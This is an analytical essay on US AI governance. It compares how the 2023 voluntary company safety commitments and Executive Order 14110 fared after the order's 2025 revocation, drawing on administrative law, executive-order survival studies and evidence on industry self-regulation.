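# Company AI safety pledges and US executive orders: which lasted better after 2025

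## What companies promised and what the president ordered, 2023 to January 2025

In 2023 the United States had no general law on the safety of advanced AI. Leading AI companies instead gave the White House voluntary commitments on how they would test and secure their most capable models. Then, on 30 October, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies a long set of instructions and required developers of the largest models to report to the government. President Donald Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. He had no power to revoke the companies' commitments, which remained in place. Which of the two lasted better depends on their legal form, what each demanded, and what "lasting" means.

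### How each kind of policy ends

The form of a policy largely settles who can end it and how quickly.

| Form | Who can undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, by passing another statute; the courts | Usually months or years |
| Executive order | Any later president; Congress, where it delegated the power; the courts | On signature |
| Final agency rule | The agency, by making a new rule; Congress; the courts | Usually months or longer |
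| Proposed agency rule | The agency, or a new president who freezes pending rules | At once |
| Guidance, including White House budget office memos | The office that issued it | At once |
| Company pledge | The company | At once |

An executive order has the force of law while it stands, but presidents can cancel their predecessors' orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a requirement that federal contractors tell their employees they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush imposed the requirement in April 1992. Bill Clinton revoked it in February 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in January 2009, each within weeks of taking office.

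Agency rules are harder to undo. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, consider them and publish a final rule, which in most cases cannot take effect for another 30 days. The Act's definition of rulemaking includes repeal, so an agency has to repeat the whole procedure to withdraw a finished rule, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024) explains. For recent rules, the Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel a rule by a fast-track resolution that the president signs. The agency may not then issue a rule that is substantially the same.

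This protection has weakened in practice. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes how agencies have skipped the comment stage by stretching the Act's exceptions, especially the one for "good cause", which courts have treated as an emergency procedure. It cites a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, that about 31% of final rules from the administration's first six months were issued without notice and comment. Courts can strike down such rules, but a rule that takes effect immediately can affect people before a court reviews it. In 2026 a federal judge threw out parts of a Justice Department rule on immigration appeals because it had skipped notice and comment, and the government appealed.

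Guidance has none of this protection. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, uses numbered memos to tell agencies how to operate, and it can withdraw one memo by issuing another. Its memo M-25-21 "rescinds and replaces" M-24-10, the Biden-era memo on agencies' own use of AI. A statute has the most protection, since no president can repeal one alone.

### The 2023 White House commitments

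Companies joined the commitments in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI came first, on 21 July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September, and Apple in July 2024, which made sixteen. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments, in substance these:

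1. Have internal and outside "red teams", people who attack a system to find its flaws, test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and bias.
2. Work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses.
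5. Develop watermarks or similar marks so that people can recognise AI-generated audio and images.
6. Publish reports on the capabilities, limits and safety tests of significant new models.
7. Prioritise research on societal risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer.

Some of the eight pledges are fairly easy to check, such as running a bounty programme for reported flaws. Others, especially the eighth, are so broad that it is hard to imagine a large AI company breaking them. None requires a company to withhold a model that does badly in its tests.

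No one was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement that some commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, called the lack of a monitoring mechanism a key design flaw. To score the companies, they had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own.

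In the July text, commitments about particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and GPT-4 and Claude 2 were among its examples of that frontier. A company that released a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 therefore did not have to red-team it or publish a report on it. For the second round, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) set the threshold at each company's own most advanced model. This mattered because several of the new signatories were far behind the frontier and could have signed the July text while committing to very little on their own models.

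In both texts, the companies also say they "intend" the promises to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The clause gives no end date and does not mention an executive order. The officials who negotiated the commitments saw them as temporary, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them "an important bridge to government action". On a plain reading, revoking a federal order could not end the commitments. If anything, it delayed the regulation that would. The clause leaves open whether a state or European law would count as such regulation, and it states only an intention, which is weaker than a duty.

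### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

The White House commitments concern testing and disclosure. A separate document, the safety framework, covers what a company should do when a test goes badly. It is a developer's published policy on testing for dangerous capabilities and on the safeguards each level of capability requires. METR, a non-profit that works on AI model safety, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September.

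At the core of most frameworks are if-then rules. One from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes, works like this:

- The threshold is a level of ability that the company calls "High". For biology and chemistry, a model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.
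- To find out whether a model is there, the company runs tests meant to draw out its full ability. Developers' methods include "uplift trials", which measure how much access to the model helps novices at a relevant task.
- If the model has crossed the line, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and security controls while development goes on.
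- Until those safeguards are ready, OpenAI does not deploy the model. At a higher level, "Critical", the safeguards have to be in place during development too, whether or not the company plans a release.

The last step is the pause commitment, the part of a framework that can cost a company real money. Of the twelve published frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The company usually sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It can also rewrite the rule, and all twelve frameworks provide for updates.

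Safety frameworks became a common promise on 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. Nine of them had also made the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The UK government lists the other seven as G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Four more companies have joined since.

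Each signatory that had not already published a framework promised to do so by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", as quoted by METR, and explain how the company would keep risks within them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not mitigate its risks enough. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed that promise in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

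### What Executive Order 14110 required

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. It lists eight guiding principles, including safety, competition, support for workers, civil rights and privacy, but nearly all of the text assigns tasks to agencies, with deadlines.

For developers, the part that mattered most was section 4.2. Biden relied there on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute, to have the Secretary of Commerce demand regular reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping non-experts make weapons or by evading human control. Such a company had to report:

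- its training plans, and how it protected the training process from attack
- who owned and held the model weights, and how it guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, and what it had done in response.

Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and power. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting rules covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences) and clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would take about twelve days to reach the 10²⁶ threshold.

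Section 4.2 covered some of the same subjects as the White House commitments, chiefly red-teaming and the security of model weights. It turned the companies' promises on these subjects into a legal duty, but only a duty to report, so a company could still release a model after sending the government alarming test results.

Biden also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models, and to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities. The rules had to go through ordinary rulemaking. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidelines for safe development and red-teaming. The Energy Department had to build tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear, chemical or biological threats, and regulators of critical infrastructure had to assess AI risks every year.

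Agencies finished much of this quickly. In July 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) reported that they had completed every task due within 270 days on schedule and made more than 200 AI-related hires. The AI Safety Institute, the new federal testing body at NIST that later became CAISI, had published draft guidelines on preventing misuse of powerful models.

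### Revocation and replacement

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 with one line in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), where it is 59th on a list of 78 revoked actions of the previous administration. The new order's opening section cites diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy as reasons, and does not mention AI. In a later section, Trump told two White House officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate.

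The requirement to send safety test results to the government and the proposed rulemaking both ended the day Trump rescinded the order, according to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Finished reports and guidelines stayed in place until someone chose to replace them. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*, Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, said the order's work was complete "whether or not it's rescinded". That is fair for the studies and recommendations, but not for the reporting duty, which was meant to run for as long as companies kept building the models it covered.

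On 23 January Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179. The order (Federal Register, 2025) made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan. Agencies had to review everything done under the Biden order and, as far as the law allowed, suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered the new policy. Until those changes were final, they had to grant every available exemption. The budget office had 60 days to revise two memos on AI and took 70, according to the dates in *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, a summary by the law firm Hunton.

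Neither of Trump's orders mentions the companies' voluntary commitments. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told the IAPP that the industry had long argued it could adopt many AI governance principles voluntarily. He said that with Biden's order gone, the country was in "a live experiment" that would test this claim.

### Four senses of durability

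Judging the results of that experiment requires deciding what counts as survival. A commitment can keep its text, its substance, its effect on conduct, or its force when following it requires sacrifice, and it can keep some of these while losing others.

The easiest thing to check is whether the text still stands. The revocation ended the force of Executive Order 14110 in a day but left the wording of the 2023 White House commitments unchanged.

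The substance of a commitment is what it requires, regardless of its title. The budget office replaced M-24-10, but Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* found that the new memo gave agencies similar guidance. Conversely, a company can keep a framework's name but remove the pause commitment.

The fact that a commitment remains in place is poor evidence that companies are following it. At the end of 2024, the White House commitments were fully in place, but Wang and colleagues could find no public evidence that eleven of the sixteen companies were protecting model weights as promised. Some may have been doing so without disclosing it, since the companies had not promised to publish such details.

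The sense of "lasting" that is hardest to observe is whether a developer keeps a commitment when doing so requires a sacrifice, because most of the time it requires little. Suppose a developer's tests put a new model over the biological threshold a month before launch. The safeguards will take three months, and a rival has just released a comparable model. The developer's commitment to pause has lasted in this sense only if it delays the launch until the safeguards are ready.

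## The case that company pledges outlast presidential orders

A new president can revoke an executive order. People who expect company pledges to last longer argue that a company's reasons for keeping its pledge mostly survive a change of government. The company has already hired the staff and built the tools to carry it out. Its customers and insurers still want safe products, it still sells in countries with their own rules, and it can still end up in court for breaking a public promise.

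Versions of this view are common among advocates of self-regulation. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance* (2025) that companies can revise their rules much faster than governments can, and that users can "vote with their dollar" for the best ones. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) makes a longer case for voluntary standards that companies would write with academics and civil society groups. They claim only that this would be better than the regulation governments can realistically produce. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed a hybrid of public and private governance. Ball joined the White House science office soon afterwards, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI governance at a crossroads*.

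When six companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026, President Trump praised the "tremendous self-policing" he was seeing, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview the same day, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model." OpenAI had just halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

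Company leaders were less forthcoming after Trump won the 2024 election. For *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories of the 2023 White House commitments whether they would stick to them. Inflection, Scale AI and Nvidia indicated that they would. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent more general statements, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

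### How long executive orders last

Research on executive orders helps this view less than one might expect, because most orders survive.

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, studied revocations of executive orders between 1937 and 2013 with survival analysis, a statistical method for estimating how long things last and what makes them end sooner. She theorizes that an order's survival depends partly on fixed features, such as its legal basis, and partly on changing politics. For instance, an order issued under divided government should last longer because the president had to moderate it, which gives successors less to object to. Presidents revoked about a quarter of the orders, according to Knowt's *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*, study notes on the paper.

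Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, replicated Thrower's main findings and extended the data to nearly 6,500 orders, ending in January 2021. They found that presidents had never revoked 74% of the non-ceremonial orders. The chance of revocation in the next presidential term was about 11%. Some orders had direct effects that are hard to reverse, such as selling land, moving equipment or assigning property to a particular use. Presidents revoked 21% of these orders and 30% of the rest.

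The table applies the two studies' findings to Executive Order 14110. The figures for Thrower come from the study notes.

| Factor | Thrower: risk of revocation | Lowande and Poznansky: chance of revocation in the next term | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next president from the other party | Higher | About 4.5 percentage points higher | Yes |
| Issued under divided government | 20% lower | About 3 points lower | Yes: Republicans held the House |
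| Recent statute behind it | 30% lower | – | Mostly no: section 4.2 relied on a Korean War-era law |
| Concerns foreign policy | 24% lower | – | Mostly no |
| Direct effects that are hard to reverse | – | About 6.6 points lower | Mostly no: it assigned tasks and reporting duties |

None of these factors made revocation likely by itself. Most orders survive the next term even when the other party takes the White House. But the averages include many orders that few voters have heard of, and this one was an election issue. The 2024 Republican platform called it "dangerous", and Trump had promised to repeal it, as Baker McKenzie's *AI tug-of-war* pointed out. The research therefore supports a fairly narrow claim, that an order is in danger if it imposes continuing duties and the other party has campaigned against it.

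Revoking an order also does not always undo its effects. In 2015 Barack Obama recalled some military equipment, including tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers, from local police forces. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but Lowande and Poznansky found that this had no practical effect on the distribution of equipment. The police had already returned the recalled items, and the Defense Department had scrapped most of them. The studies and guidelines completed under Executive Order 14110 could similarly survive its revocation, though the reporting duty could not.

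Neither study measures how long company pledges last, so the other half of the comparison has to rest on theory and on companies' incentives.

### Private governance theory

Much of the theory comes from environmental law. *Private Environmental Governance* (Vandenbergh, 2013) defined private governance as using private standards, monitoring, enforcement and dispute resolution to pursue public goals. Congress had passed no major environmental statute since 1990, but private rules had kept spreading. Private certification systems covered 14% of the world's temperate forests and 7% of its fisheries. Companies were spending over $500 million a year on environmental investigations before commercial deals, more than the $400 million budget of the Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement office. In a study of over 1,000 firms, about 40% imposed environmental requirements on their suppliers.

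Vandenbergh and Gilligan's *Beyond Gridlock* (2015) added the idea of "policy plasticity", the extent to which an organisation can put a measure into practice. A carbon tax may be the best climate policy in theory, but it scores badly because Congress is unlikely to pass one. Private measures are weaker but score well because they don't need Congress. Vandenbergh made a similar argument in a 2020 Inside Climate News Q&A, during the first Trump administration's rollback of environmental rules. He said companies were still cutting emissions because customers, lenders, investors and employees wanted them to.

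An obvious worry is greenwashing, where a company advertises environmental virtue it lacks. *Going Private* (Legal Planet, 2018), a review of Vandenbergh and Gilligan's later book, gives their answer that companies break government regulations too. They do, but the comparison with AI pledges is still loose. A supplier that ignores a big retailer's environmental terms can lose the contract, and a forest owner can lose its certification. The 2023 White House commitments gave no customer or certifier similar power over the signatories.

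### No signature from the president

No president can cancel a company's promise, and AI companies do not replace their leaders every time the White House changes hands.

A company can cancel its own pledge as fast as a president can cancel an order, but defenders of pledges can reply that companies and presidents have different incentives. Presidents gain politically from reversing an opponent's policy, and Lowande and Poznansky point out that this is true even when the reversal has no practical effect. A company that drops a pledge is reversing itself, and has to explain why to people who may have believed the pledge.

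The government can also pressure a company to abandon its rules. Security Boulevard's *AI Governance by Terms of Service Is Not Governance at All* (2026) describes how the government tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", in effect to get access to its models on terms that would override its internal guardrails. A court was sceptical, citing a lack of statutory authority and procedural safeguards. So the government could not simply override the company's rules by decree, as a president can revoke a predecessor's order. But the dispute showed that keeping such rules can put a company in conflict with its own government.

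### Safety work already under way

To keep a promise to red-team its models, a company hires testers, builds evaluation tools and adds a step to its release process. Once these exist, using them costs less than setting them up did, and a manager who wants to remove them has to take responsibility for what the tests would have caught. Practices can also spread. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes a cycle in which companies work out how to meet a voluntary goal, and their methods prove workable and become the industry's best practice.

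Much of the cost of safety testing recurs, however, because testers need salaries and computing time. Each round of tests also takes up part of the schedule before a launch. A company can cut back by letting a testing team shrink or giving it less time. Soon after the revocation, the technology author Kate O'Neill said in American Banker's *Trump ditched Biden's executive order on AI. What changes?* that safety policies companies had announced in relation to the order were already "gone".

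Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP told FedScoop that companies were unlikely to stop investing in many of the areas the White House commitments covered, even if the commitments went away. He is probably right about work that also improves a product, such as fixing security flaws. But this suggests that companies do such work for reasons other than the pledge. Anyone who cares mainly about what companies do can accept that, but it offers little reassurance about promises that companies have no other reason to keep.

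### Customers, insurers, investors and employees

A business that builds on an AI model bears some of the cost when the model goes wrong. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models how this gives the developer a reason to invest in safety. Safer AI lowers costs for the firms that use it, so the developer can charge them more for access. Competition among those firms generally increases the investment. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) describes insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence as other ways for buyers and investors to apply pressure.

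Some of this pressure already exists. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), some insurers have begun moving to exclude AI-related harms from their policies, while others sell special cover for them. Both give business customers a reason to ask how safe a model is. Alenka Grealish, an analyst at the research firm Celent, told *American Banker* that the revocation would make little difference to banks, since they remained heavily regulated and worried about their reputations. Employees also add to the pressure if AI companies resemble the firms Vandenbergh studied, which found it hard to recruit and keep staff without addressing environmental issues.

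These buyers mainly want protection from harm to themselves. A bank will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes with its customers' money, but it gains little from the model refusing to help a stranger make a pathogen. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* leaves catastrophic risks out of its analysis, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that market forces may be too weak where developers do not pay for the harm they cause to others.

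In Vandenbergh's account, shoppers and investors who pressed companies to cut carbon emissions were acting in the market on the same preferences they might have expressed by voting. They were mostly not protecting themselves from those particular companies. But the business customers of AI companies may not feel as strongly about biological weapons as some shoppers do about carbon.

### One practice for many countries

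Large AI companies sell the same models around the world. Mueller and Yoo argue that private standards are easier to apply across borders than national regulations, and a company with one set of procedures avoids the trouble of maintaining several. Most tests for dangerous capabilities in frontier models examine the model itself, so a company that has run them to satisfy a European regulator gains almost nothing by skipping them for the American release.

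A company that follows one practice worldwide could still choose a lax one, and it can keep a product out of a demanding market or change it only for that market. If a practice survives because Europe requires it, European law arguably deserves the credit. Defenders of pledges can accept this and keep most of their argument, since they predict that the practice will survive a change of president. Safety tests done to satisfy European regulators give Americans much the same protection as tests required by the US government.

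### Legal exposure

The companies took on some legal risk when they made the White House commitments public. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) explains that a company that breaks its word could face action from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, under the ban on unfair and deceptive practices. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, from another law firm, Kelley Drye, states more firmly that "the FTC can enforce these pledges".

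Such a case would be hard to win. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organisation, notes that liability for deception ordinarily requires a material statement, omission or promise that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers. Few consumers choose a chatbot because of how its developer guards model weights. Kelley Drye itself acknowledged that words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" left the companies "wiggle room". A company can also make deception harder to prove by announcing a weaker policy before acting on it.

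Private lawsuits could also press companies to keep their pledges. Wildeford argues that negligence claims can rest on industry best practice, which often comes from voluntary commitments. Mueller and Yoo say that following an accepted standard can help a company show that it took reasonable care. A company that drops a precaution while its rivals keep it may therefore have to defend the choice in court after an accident. Directors face some risk too. Safra Center for Ethics' *AI Governance at a Crossroads* notes that existing case law holds boards liable for failing to oversee "mission critical" operations, which increasingly involve AI. None of these suits needs the White House's approval. The FTC also opened an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, even though the president favours self-policing.

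### What the view predicts

Mueller and Yoo also count the threat of regulation among the most powerful reasons for companies to adopt strict standards voluntarily. Much of the federal threat disappeared in January 2025, so the period since then tests whether the other reasons are strong enough. If they are, the record should look something like this:

- Companies leave their pledges in place and do not treat the revocation of Executive Order 14110 as a reason to withdraw them.
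- Work that was routine by the end of 2024, such as red-teaming and reports on new models, continues at about the same rate. Safeguards already in use survive even when a company rewrites the policy behind them, as some of Anthropic's did.
- Companies that depend on business customers or European sales keep more of their promises than companies that do not.
- Where pledges do weaken, the changes follow events at particular companies and do not bunch together after January 2025.

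The argument is weakest for commitments to pause. Customers who want a safe model usually want it soon, so they have little reason to press for a pause, and courts mostly act after something has gone wrong.

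## The case that company pledges weaken once pressure lifts

A promise to pause takes effect when a model is ready and customers are waiting, which is when it is hardest to keep. People who expect company pledges to weaken usually argue that companies accept this burden in the hope of avoiding a more burdensome law. Once a law becomes unlikely, a company has much less reason to hold back.

### Restraint as a way to avoid a law

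Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, turned this idea into an economic model of pollution. Consumers in the model can push for a law, but campaigning takes time and money. Companies can therefore prevent the law by voluntarily cleaning up just enough that the remaining benefit to consumers of a law isn't worth the campaign. If campaigning becomes harder, companies can prevent the law with less cleanup.

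The three economists also looked at real releases of toxic chemicals. They used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that this growth led companies to release less. Because conservationists are also customers and employees, some of the reduction may have come from the market pressure that defenders of pledges emphasise. But Jennifer Nash, in a chapter published by the National Academies, points out that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and the government distrust, which fits the model.

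For a single company, the argument comes down to an inequality. The company keeps a pledge if

c ≤ r + pL

where c is the cost of keeping the pledge, r is the reputational loss from breaking it, p is the added chance that breaking it brings regulation, and L is what that regulation would cost the company.

An invented developer has r = 15 and L = 100. It has promised to pause if its safeguards are not ready, which would cost it 40, and to run a bounty programme for reported flaws, which costs 10. While the government is threatening to regulate, p is 0.3, but it falls to 0.1 under a new president.

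| Pledge | Cost of keeping it | Cost of breaking it at p = 0.3 | Cost of breaking it at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 40 | 15 + 30 = 45: the developer keeps it | 15 + 10 = 25: the developer breaks it |
| Bounty programme | 10 | 45: the developer keeps it | 25: the developer keeps it |

The pause commitment fails if p drops below 0.25. The bounty programme would survive even at p = 0, because dropping it would damage the developer's reputation by more than the savings are worth. So after a change of government, a company can abandon its most important promise and keep most of the others, even if no one there has changed their mind about safety.

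p needs careful estimation because it covers only what one company's breach adds to the chance of regulation. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the consequences of failing to self-regulate often fall on a whole industry, which tempts each company to free ride on the others. Congress will probably not notice if one small developer among sixteen signatories breaks its word, so p for such a company may have been close to zero even in 2023.

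The threat of regulation may have been low for every company from the start. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) examines agreements in which a government offers companies good publicity and modest technical help for reaching environmental goals. In its model, these agreements can be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out stronger ones, whereas earlier papers had treated them as a cheap way to pre-empt regulation. The 2023 White House commitments partly fit Lyon's description, since Congress was not close to passing an AI safety law. If the companies never had much to fear, the revocation of Executive Order 14110 and the policy change that followed removed less pressure than it seems.

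### Evidence from other industries

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a well-known test of pledges without penalties. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s, the decade in which an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the main US trade association created the programme and required every member to adopt it.

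The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. But companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, in a yearly report that the chief executive signed. No outsider had to check the reports. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

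*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with non-members, using emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. It weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. It then calculated whether each facility polluted more or less than its size and line of business would predict.

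Dirtier companies were more likely to belong to the programme. In the main analysis, members also improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was not statistically significant in a stricter analysis that relied only on companies that joined or left during the period, so King and Lenox warned against concluding that the programme had made its members worse, though they found no evidence that it had helped them improve. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, but after 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at the same rate. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it.

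AI safety frameworks have a similar design, and outsiders know less about AI companies than King and Lenox knew about chemical plants, which had to report their emissions to the government every year. The study shows that a pledge without penalties may achieve little even while the public is angry, but it does not show what happens when a threat disappears.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's self-regulation, which the scholar Joseph Rees considered highly successful. Rees wrote that the industry's safety institute had a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice gave its own assessments to the Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. There were also fewer nuclear operators than chemical companies, and they faced less competition, so the regulator may not fully explain the success.

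The chemical industry later tightened its programme by replacing the old codes and adding a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the same article, Lenox said the industry had been cleaning up mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined when US industrial facilities that had committed to regulate themselves followed through. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators kept a close watch on them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful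 but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

The result on threats doesn't fit well with the inequality, in which a bigger threat always makes a pledge safer. A company that makes a pledge only to escape punishment may never do much to carry it out. The result on surveillance fits the inequality better. The closest thing to surveillance of frontier AI developers in the United States was the reporting requirement that ended with Executive Order 14110.

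Neither study follows a set of pledges through a change of government, but a British campaign to reduce salt in food is a rough example. In 2003 the Food Standards Agency aimed to cut average salt consumption from 9.5 grams a day to 6, and in 2006 it published voluntary targets for 85 types of food. It tracked the salt in products with a database and the salt people ate with national urine surveys. Between 2004 and 2011 the salt in breakfast cereals fell by 57% and in sweet biscuits by 25%, according to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”*.

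Then a new coalition government moved nutrition policy to the Department of Health, which relied on collective action with industry and gave up the agency's leading role. *To Legislate or Not to Legislate* reports that British salt experts claimed this change slowed the campaign for three years. Their claim deserves some caution because they had feared this outcome from the start. Still, the targets were voluntary both before and after 2011, so the repeal of a law could not explain any slowdown.

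### What rivals do

So far c, the cost of keeping a pledge, has been fixed, but in a race it depends on what other companies do. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026), argues that any company that pauses loses ground to competitors that don't, and that the pressure to weaken commitments grows with the commercial stakes. A company can give in to this pressure even if no one there is negligent.

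Suppose the invented developer has one rival. If both pause, the developer loses only 10, because customers have nowhere else to go. If it pauses and the rival launches, it loses 40. At p = 0.3, the developer keeps its promise either way, because it would lose 45 by breaking it. At p = 0.1, it would lose only 25 by breaking its promise, so it will pause only if it expects its rival to pause too. Two developers that trusted each other could both keep their promises, but a launch by either would end the arrangement.

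Competition and the loss of federal pressure can together weaken a pledge. A company may truthfully say that competition made it drop a pledge it would have kept under the earlier threat of regulation. Some companies' policies include a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards, or makes them conditional, depending on what rivals do.

Companies often accept disadvantages that their rivals avoid, for instance when they pay above the market rate or refuse certain customers. The race argument is sometimes overstated to imply that no company could ever do this. A developer with a clear lead can probably survive a delay of a few weeks. Racing also makes accidents more likely, and a bad one could hurt a company far more than the delay would.

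### Companies that write and judge their own rules

A company that finds a pledge too burdensome can revise it first instead of openly breaking it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticises AI companies for making such revisions unilaterally, and says the only form of accountability is self-reporting without external verification. The claim about accountability is slightly overstated, because Wang and colleagues scored the companies from outside, though only on public evidence.

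Rewriting a policy lowers r in the inequality. When a company releases a model in breach of its own policy, critics can easily explain what it did wrong. If the company instead revises the policy several months before the release, critics have to compare two long documents and explain why the difference matters, and the company can say that it has learned from experience. Some revisions are improvements, which makes it harder to spot the ones that aren't.

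The company can also leave the rule unchanged and decide that it does not apply. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, as saying that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. But a pledge can lose its force this way, and outsiders would struggle to detect it.

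Gallagher compares this with financial accounting. Auditors hold American companies to standards written by a separate non-profit body under a federal regulator's supervision, not by the companies themselves.

### Forecasts made before the revocation

Even some supporters of safety frameworks had doubts about relying on them. In October 2023 the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who was helping to refine and promote the idea, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that good policies could dramatically reduce risk, but he did not consider voluntary ones a substitute for regulation.

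Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht went further in July 2024, writing that safety frameworks "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". As Gallagher summarises their reasoning, developers depend on investors and providers of computing power, who will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. Even a company that initially cares about safety has to maximise profits to stay at the frontier. Their forecast was based on financial incentives and did not depend on who won the presidential election that November.

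After the election, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that there would be "less federal pressure for AI companies to act in the public interest", and that compliance and safety would lose priority under Trump. Prem Trivedi, policy director of New America's Open Technology Institute, expected much less pressure on companies to be open about their training data and about how they had considered the risk of biased or discriminatory effects. Trivedi did not consider the 2023 White House commitments "game-changing" in the first place.

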